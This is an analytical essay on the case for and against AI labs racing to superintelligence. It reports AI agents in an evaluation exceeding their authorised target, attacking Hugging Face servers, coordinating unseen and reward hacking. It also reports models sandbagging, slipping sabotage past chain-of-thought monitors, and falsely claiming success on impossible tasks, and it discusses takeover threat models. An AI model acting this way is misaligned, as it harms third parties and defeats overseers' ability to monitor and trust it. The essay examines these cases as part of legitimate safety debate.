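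Giving governments the decision might just replace one kind of pressure to race with another. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In the scenario, OpenBrain's committee includes government officials, and in one ending it still votes to continue.

Many people at the labs see the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. They want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

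That is a problem for anyone relying on premise 3, which depends on the leading lab restraining itself. In its own policy, Anthropic suggests it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. A lab with a lead could give outsiders that power over its own models before any law required it, but under version 3.0 Anthropic asks for their opinion and makes the decision itself.

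## Does building faster help solve alignment?

Premise 4 of the racing argument is that alignment is unsolved and that solving it needs frontier models. Senior people at the leading labs agree that it is unsolved. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". The dispute is over whether researchers need frontier models to solve alignment, and whether building those models faster makes a solution more likely to arrive before the danger does.

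### What remains unsolved

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the task it is given. Value alignment means that it keeps to honest and humane principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. He considers value alignment the most important part in the long run. Developers can't train a model in every situation where it will be used, and nobody can reliably predict how its principles will carry over to new ones.

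Labs have two main ways of instilling good behaviour. In the first, a grader, usually another AI, rewards a model during training for actions that fit a written set of principles. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case but is brittle in situations that training did not cover. The second is to shape the text a model first learns from, so that it starts out with good tendencies. Later training can undo this, because a model under pressure to reach very hard goals can learn to reason its way around its principles.

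Without a good theory of how training generalises, labs have to test their models. OpenAI's main bet is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. As long as training rewards only the outcome and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to disguise what it is doing. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it out.

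GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reported at the launch that Astra never did.

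However, Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it has seen Astra evade monitoring mostly in tests that called for it. Still, The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI was "deeply worried" by the trend because chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

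Astra's better scores are probably real progress, but a good score is weaker evidence when the model can hide its reasoning. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that the progress may not last.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, as proof that it had broken in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of those 198 were impossible because the flaw could not be used to retrieve the data.

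Agents that were stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

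The agents were trying to pass the test. Most had already worked out the hidden data by cheating, but they had wrongly concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the data, so this effort didn't improve their scores.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, then took part anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent sent it a "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to join. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea. Pachocki cites this as an example of brittle training, because the agents respected a rule against manipulating people while breaking into other people's computers.

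OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. The first is known as reward hacking. A decade ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The agents in July could do far more damage in pursuit of a score. During one of the training runs behind the prototype, complex cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced it.

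The attack shows how badly today's training can fail, but OpenAI had left many of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These are the company's own estimates, made in hindsight.

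People were also slow to see what was happening. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but those on call decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, ten weeks after the first message. Running the existing monitors and taking the early signs seriously would probably have shortened that delay, but more capable models would not obviously have done so.

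### Studying models that can misbehave

The usual argument for a careful lab to build frontier models is that some dangers appear only in very capable ones. Researchers can't learn how to stop hundreds of agents from conspiring by studying a model incapable of conspiring. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* used this argument in 2023 to explain why a company so worried about AI would build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but state the argument fairly: results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, in which case slowing frontier AI would slow alignment research too. Amodei thinks extra time for safety work became useful only recently.

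The field's history gives this argument considerable support. Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment has usually been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models began to reason in writing. No experiment on 2023 models could have produced a swarm like the one in July.

But a lab can study such failures without having the most advanced model. The prototype behind the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. A lab that stayed four months behind the frontier, about where Epoch put the best open models, could study most of the same failures four months later. That delay would matter if the leader's model caused irreversible harm in the meantime. A careful lab in the lead would see the new danger earlier,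 but in its own model and before anyone knew how to handle it.

Some researchers don't need to build a frontier model. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI after the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the editing.

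Safety researchers inside a frontier lab have much more freedom than outside researchers. They can retrain a model to see whether a fix works, and they don't need an invitation. This is a real advantage, but it is also a good argument for giving outsiders a legal right of access, which would bring some of the same benefit without adding another competitor.

Progress in capabilities can also take research tools away. Reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible in 2024, and stronger ones are now eroding it. If labs had stayed longer with models whose reasoning they could read, researchers would have had more time to learn from them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of models is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers learn less from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Researchers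 can still study the old models, but what they learn may come too late for the new ones.

### Letting AI do the research

Capable AI could also do alignment research. Alexander's Plan C and Aschenbrenner's plan both depend on this, and it is a priority at OpenAI, where Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. The paper's AI agents outperformed people on one measurable problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

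A broader test followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a training method before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests and combined the scores so that a method got zero overall unless it improved every one. The agents could read one another's results and code but were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged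 the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

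Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is partly due to luck. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

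Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the situation the racing argument relies on, in which a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated safety audit, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures. They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is a serious gap because Pachocki warns that hard training can wear away good tendencies a model learned earlier.

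The study has a bolder title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate because the agents worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure.

The study also weakens the case for frontier access. Most of the models the agents corrected were tiny by current standards, with two to seven billion parameters. The agents ran on a much stronger model, but researchers can pay to use such a model without building one. Researchers far behind the frontier can therefore do at least some alignment research, though a method that works on a small model may fail on a very capable one.

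### Work that people can't check

A computer program could score everything the agents did in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, but much alignment research can't be scored that way. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince a lab that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AI systems involved is trying to sabotage the work.

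In one plan, each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals. This requires judging how much good behaviour in tests reveals about behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistakes. People are bad at both tasks, so human approval is an unreliable guide for training AI to do them. An AI trained to win approval will tend to make the errors its reviewers are least likely to catch.

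Research agents that run on the same model and learned from the same data are more likely to share blind spots than a varied group of people. Suppose that three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one case out of 1,000. If their errors all come from the same blind spot, all three will miss it in one case out of ten, so assuming independence would underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

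In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment a lab might release a dangerous model before anyone noticed. Today's models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found much less cheating, in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the reported results came from cheating. But these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and the monitor that looked for cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it could share their blind spots. Anthropic warns that monitoring might work less well on future models.

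AI could also help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI, including ways to detect scheming. That is probably the best answer to Bowkis and colleagues, who themselves see promise in breaking hard judgements into parts that people can supervise. But they warn that nobody has a good way to recombine the parts when their errors are related. And if the AI doing the checking might be scheming, the lab needs evidence about that AI from another source.

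### When everything speeds up

A better model may help a racing lab do more alignment research, but it will usually speed up capabilities research too, so the next, more dangerous model arrives sooner. Whether building faster helps solve alignment depends on which kind of research speeds up more.

Capabilities research will probably gain more than alignment research because its results are usually easy to measure, so researchers can train a model, score it and try again. Pachocki says current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but they expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record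 in mid-August. This shows how quickly research in general is speeding up, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that research is for safety.

Astra's results are some evidence on the other side, since OpenAI improved both capability and several measures of alignment in the same model. But Pachocki, who oversaw this work, still thinks alignment may not progress fast enough relative to general intelligence.

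Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, there would be less time for checks that nobody can hurry. Some faults appear only after months of use, and outside reviewers need time to understand an unfamiliar system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that legislation, public debate and institutions adapt slowly.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that a dangerous level of AI is 24 months away at today's pace. Aligning it takes 18 months of research followed by six months of trials, so the trials end just in time. Now AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research. The dangerous system arrives after 12 months and the alignment research takes nine, which leaves only three months for the six-month trials. Alignment research would have to go three times as fast as today to make up for capabilities going twice as fast. The required speed rises steeply from there:

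| Speed of capabilities research | Dangerous AI arrives after | Speed of alignment research needed to complete the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 24 months | Today's pace |
| 2 times | 12 months | 3 times |
| 3 times | 8 months | 9 times |
| 4 times | 6 months | No speed is enough |

A defender of racing can answer that AI will also shorten the trials, by running thousands at once or simulating months of use, and it surely will shorten some. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It eventually wants shutdowns to be fully automatic. But the faster the checks become, the more a lab has to trust AI to do them, which brings back the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

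The balance between alignment and capabilities research is also partly a choice. A pause like the one in Plan C would shift it towards alignment, which would be far better than speeding up both. But until the leading labs pause, competition gives them a strong incentive to put most of their AI and computing power into capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices.

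Racing can make safety research less useful, too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe while its capabilities stay within the range that its developer knows how to handle. Much of today's safety research measures how close an AI system is to the edge of that range. Those measurements help little if the developer can't stop when it reaches the edge. The pauses of 2026 suggest that labs can stop for weeks, which may be enough to repair a known fault but not to solve alignment.

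### The compute overhang

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave avoiding a compute overhang as another reason to develop AI early. If developers stopped for three years while computing power doubled every year, the next model could use eight times as much as the last. Capability might then jump in one large step instead of three smaller ones, leaving fewer chances to discover problems. OpenAI argued that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, and so more time to work out safety by experiment.

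The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and it came from agents that people could still stop. If developers had gone straight from the models of 2023 to a model far more capable than Astra, the first warning might have been much worse.

But AI companies' own orders drive much of the growth in computing power, which the argument treats as happening whatever they do. Pachocki writes that after OpenAI saw consistent returns to scale around 2017, it sought far more computing power than it had originally planned because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. Its demand for computing power has grown greatly since its 2023 statement. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank and Oracle that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years.

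Spending on that scale fits badly with a wish to keep the overhang small. Training models sooner uses computing power that already exists, but building datacentres adds more. OpenAI could reply that chips in use are not an overhang, which is true while development continues. If a treaty or an accident stops development, though, a later restart could use all those chips. The more a company builds, the stronger its argument that stopping would be dangerous, even though its own building helped create that danger.

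A large stock of chips could also allow a jump in AI capabilities without any pause beforehand. Developers could switch datacentres from serving customers to running automated researchers, and if those researchers found much more efficient training methods, existing chips could suddenly support far more capable AI. The overhang is therefore a reasonable worry about a halt during which chip production continues, but a weaker objection to pacing, under which developers would keep training models in smaller steps. It does not justify buying computing power as fast as possible.

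### Speed for defence

The strongest argument Pachocki finds for quickly training much smarter models is defence, rather than any of these. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones available to secure critical infrastructure. Later, people may also need AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent protection against new threats, such as engineered pathogens.

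Defence is a serious reason for careful developers to have very capable AI, especially if less careful ones will soon have it too. But this doesn't show that building faster helps with alignment. The need for defence makes alignment more urgent, because a defensive system needs access to whatever it protects. Pachocki says defensive systems must be aligned as well as powerful. He wants researchers to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and developers to coordinate on slowing down where they need more time to be confident in both.

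## What is winning worth if alignment is unsolved?

Premise 5 of the racing argument is that winning is worth the risk that racing adds. President Trump put it more bluntly in September 2026, when he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The critics' central objection is that this is false if nobody can control a superintelligence, because the first developer to build one would lose control of it and face the same consequences as everyone else.

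### Arms race or suicide race

Tegmark made this objection in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), his reply to Amodei's entente strategy. In an arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in what Tegmark calls a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it. His argument depends on that order of events, not on when AGI arrives.

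Amodei hoped the entente might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the kind of lead they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark thinks the more likely result is an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

He complains that most of what companies call alignment only trains a model not to say bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which would leave the views intact. AGI would need goals that match humanity's interests and that stay the same as it improves itself. This criticism is a little dated, because labs now also train and test models on what they do, but his distinction between what a model says and what goals it has remains useful.

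Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He won't accept a company's claim that it has a plan but is hiding it from competitors. A company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner could control its AGI, so it should want the winner to have the plan. A lab could reasonably withhold details that would also help rivals build more capable AI. Otherwise, the challenge is a fair test of any lab that claims to be racing for safety, since such a lab should be eager to give its alignment methods away.

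Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could provide almost everything people are excited about, including new medicines and safer roads. Governments would allow any AI tool that met national safety standards. They would forbid AGI until its developer could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers must by showing a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Companies would then have a strong financial reason to solve alignment. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for other products. He thinks beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

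If tool AI can provide most of the benefits, the prize for reaching AGI first is much smaller than racers suppose. But Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, so a regulator can't use his definition to determine which systems can be controlled. A very capable assistant that obeys its user could also help that user build an AGI that nobody controls. The standards would therefore have to limit what obedient tools can do, which would sacrifice some of their benefits.

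### Why the builder's intentions might not matter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the objection in its most absolute form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. On the book's website, they reject the racing argument directly in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*

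Yudkowsky and Soares write that modern methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. People normally solve such problems through a lot of trial and error, but an error with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. They also think AI engineers lack the scientific understanding to succeed on the first try. Physicists understood the Chernobyl reactor well, and its operators had a safety manual, though they neglected it. AI engineers have no such manual, and Yudkowsky and Soares give them "almost no chance of success".

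The winner's character is therefore irrelevant. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," Yudkowsky and Soares write. A defender of racing might answer that a careful lab differs from a careless one in its methods as well as its intentions, since it tests more, monitors more and stops sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that these habits help only if somebody knows what to test for and how to fix the problems the tests find.

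They conclude that everyone has to stop. If every builder fails, it makes no difference which one goes first, and one careful lab dropping out would not reduce the danger. They say getting everyone to stop might not even be very hard, since the main obstacle is that world leaders don't yet realise the danger.

### A probability, not a certainty

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, and perhaps can't settle, how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

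Humanity could still survive in several ways. Alignment might be a difficult engineering problem that careful people can solve. A misaligned AI might try to seize power too early and fail, as many human plotters have. Before superintelligence arrives, accidents might frighten governments into acting, or AI might become good enough to defend against later systems. But none of these is certain enough to rely on, and a faster race leaves less time for any of them to happen.

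Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists wrongly assume an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers find that real models are much more psychologically complex and inherit many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. He said the AI that wants only paperclips is a deliberately simple example, and that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred different things would have just as much reason to take the resources people need. Amodei has better evidence about present models, but the argument is about far more capable ones, which nobody has yet observed.

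In November 2026 Amodei listed three things that he thinks determine whether people lose control of a model: how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. All three take time, and a lab in a close race has little of it.

Critics of racing don't need to show that catastrophe is nearly certain, since most people would probably refuse a 10% or even 1% risk of it. Some therefore avoid calling the race suicidal, a word that commits them to defending a probability near 100%. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone means 800 million deaths on average. But it also means a 90% chance that there is a prize for winning, so someone who badly fears a rival's victory may still want to race. It is easier to show that the risk is unacceptable to the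 public than that racing is against the racer's own interest.

### Whether people fear misuse or accidents

Whether racing seems wise depends heavily on whether a person fears misuse or accidents more. Misuse means people deliberately do harm with AI that works as they intend. An accident, in this debate, means the AI does something its developers did not intend, which could include taking over.

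Someone who mainly fears misuse, and who trusts their own lab more than the others, has good reasons to race:

- Whoever controls AGI could have unprecedented power over everyone else, so it is important to get there before a ruthless government or chief executive does.
- There may be a dangerous period when many people have AI that can help make a biological weapon and nobody yet has AI that can stop them. A responsible lab could shorten that period by building a defensive system quickly.
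- Preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards is difficult. A lab might therefore advance as fast as it can internally while releasing as little as possible, just enough to pay for the work.

A well-meaning person with a certain view of the danger might accept any of these reasons without secretly wanting power.

Racing to superintelligence looks terrible to someone who mainly fears accidents. A lab in a hurry tends to choose the easiest fix that makes a problem disappear from its tests. It builds the simplest system that works, even if nobody understands how it works, and spends less time checking whether the system is deceiving its testers. A lab can reduce misuse by restricting access to a model, but that does little to stop a misaligned model from causing harm inside the lab.

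The two groups disagree about speed but want many of the same things. Audits, licences, protected model weights and safeguards that users can't easily defeat would reduce both dangers.

One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* considered it crucial to compare loss of control with permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody intervenes, and the chance of doom at 5–25%. This is an outsider's guess, but anyone who held those views would understandably worry more about who wins.

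But the two dangers are connected, because a dictator can use superintelligence to rule forever only if he can control it. Suppose that when people keep control, permanent dictatorship follows 60% of the time. If they keep control 90% of the time, the overall chance of dictatorship is 54%. If they keep control only 30% of the time, it falls to 18%, but the chance of losing control rises from 10% to 70%. So when people know less about alignment, a lab has more reason to fear that a rival will lose control of superintelligence than that the rival will use it to rule, and the lab itself may be no better at keeping control.

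Someone who fears tyranny more than extinction can still oppose the race. If neither side built superintelligence, neither could use it to conquer the other, and both would keep roughly the nuclear deterrence they have now. This outcome depends on both sides holding back.

### A worked example

A simple calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, can combine these fears. A catastrophe counts as 0. Aligned superintelligence counts as 1 if the careful lab builds it and 0.5 if its rival does, because the rival might misuse it.

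Let *p* be the chance that the careful lab is first, *c* the risk of catastrophe if it is, and *r* the risk if the rival is. The expected value is then

*p*(1 − *c*) + 0.5(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

Without racing, the careful lab has a 0.3 chance of being first. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2 if it wins and 0.4 if the rival wins. This gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, which comes to 0.45. Racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first to 0.7, but it also makes both developers take more risks. The result depends on how much more:

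| | Chance that the careful lab is first | Risk if the careful lab wins | Risk if the rival wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No racing** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| **Racing adds some risk** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.565 |
| **Racing adds a lot of risk** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

Racing is better in the second row and worse in the third. If racing added no risk, the careful lab's better chance of winning would raise the expected value from 0.45 to 0.65. Each 0.1 that racing adds to both risks lowers the expected value by 0.085. If the rival's risk stays 0.1 above the careful lab's, racing stops being worthwhile when the careful lab's risk reaches about 0.45.

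Now suppose that the two sides could instead agree to slow down. If the agreement holds, the expected value is 0.81 (for example, with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a shared success worth 0.9). If it fails, the expected value returns to 0.45. Trying for an agreement is better than the more favourable version of racing if the chance of success exceeds about 32%. It is always better than the less favourable version, which is worth 0.41, because even a failed attempt is worth 0.45.

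These thresholds are sensitive to the assumed values. If a failed attempt at agreement let the rival get further ahead, so that failure was worth only 0.35, the chance of success would have to exceed about 47%. The calculation also assumes that the careful lab can more than double its chance of winning by racing, which is unlikely if its rival speeds up too.

### Which numbers each side disputes

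Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the risk estimates. Suppose that catastrophe is 99% likely whoever builds superintelligence and whether or not anyone races. The expected value is then 0.0065 without racing and 0.0085 with it. Racing is slightly better, but both values are close to zero. If a slowdown would last until somebody solved alignment, and so still be worth 0.81, pursuing it would be better than racing even if its chance of success were only about one in 400. Someone with these beliefs could therefore think a treaty very unlikely and still put nearly all their effort into getting one.

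Amodei gave a quite different estimate in 2023, putting the risk at 10–25%, according to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. If the careful lab's risk when racing were 25% and its rival's 35%, racing would be worth about 0.62, well above 0.45. But Amodei's estimate was for AI in general, and it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from racing.

Amodei's later statements suggest the added risk could be large. In September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it for alignment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, a lab that races through that time gives up the reduction. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, so he still considers a rival's victory much worse than a win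 for the democracies.

That judgement enters the calculation as a value of 0.5 for the rival's success. Someone who assigns this value would be indifferent between the rival certainly building aligned superintelligence and a coin toss that decides whether the careful lab builds it or everyone dies. Anyone who would refuse the coin toss should give the rival's success a higher value.

If the rival's success were worth nothing, racing would be the better choice even if it added a lot of risk, with an expected value of 0.35 compared with 0.24 for not racing. If the rival's success were worth as much as the careful lab's, racing would be slightly worse even if it added only some risk, at 0.64 compared with 0.66. With the higher risks, racing is worthwhile only for someone who values the rival's success at less than about 0.37 times the careful lab's. Two people who agree on every technical fact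 about alignment could therefore still disagree about racing because one fears Beijing more.

Alexander would also prefer a global pause, so he disagrees with the critics mostly about the chance of an agreement. Tegmark disputes several of the numbers, because he thinks AGI is likely to escape control whoever builds it. He also thinks tool AI makes the alternative to racing much more attractive than racers assume.

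### Risking other people's lives

An expected value adds up everyone's gains and losses but leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to the gamble. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström notes that this driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his models may put at risk.

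The benefits of AI are much greater than five minutes, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. Häggström thinks these differences only strengthen the duty of restraint, because so many more lives are at stake. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

He finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, though they wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that, and the good result does not show that they were entitled to take the risk.

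How much risk is acceptable is partly a personal judgement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and he set his own at 2%. He reasons that AI might save humanity from other dangers that could destroy it. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one model at a time. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below half.

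Consent on this scale is hard to define. A patient can refuse an operation, but no large project would ever go ahead if everyone it affected could veto it. Any weaker rule leaves some people exposed to a risk they rejected. Häggström therefore asks for democratic rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he saw none of this, although polls suggested that a silent majority, at least in the West, wanted to slow the race.

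The demand for consent is awkward for people who justify racing in the name of democracy. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's call to "arm democracies with AI" and objects that the companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Even a vote by the American public would not fully answer this objection, because most of the people at risk live in other countries.

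### What the racers answer

Amodei largely concedes the point about legitimacy. When Anderson Cooper asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

Amodei has also explained why he doesn't simply wait for it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI advances much faster than legislatures act, so if a lab waited for permission, others might go ahead first. This is a real difficulty, but AI moves so fast partly because the labs are racing, so they can't fairly use their own speed as the reason for not asking.

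Another answer is that holding back also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, such as someone with an incurable disease who would wait ten more years for a cure. This is personal for Amodei, who survived an early-stage cancer that he says would not have been treatable fifty years ago. The argument has weight, but failing to rescue people from an existing danger is different from creating a new one for everybody. Patients, who have not been asked, might also prefer to wait if the treatment came with a substantial chance of killing their children.

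The most persuasive answer is that a rival may impose the risk anyway. Suppose a reckless driver is about to take the taxi over the gap whatever the passengers want, and a more careful driver could grab the wheel and improve their chances. The passengers would probably want the careful driver to do it, and few would complain about not being asked first. Likewise, if a careless lab really is going to build superintelligence soon, a careful lab can claim to be reducing a risk that people already face.

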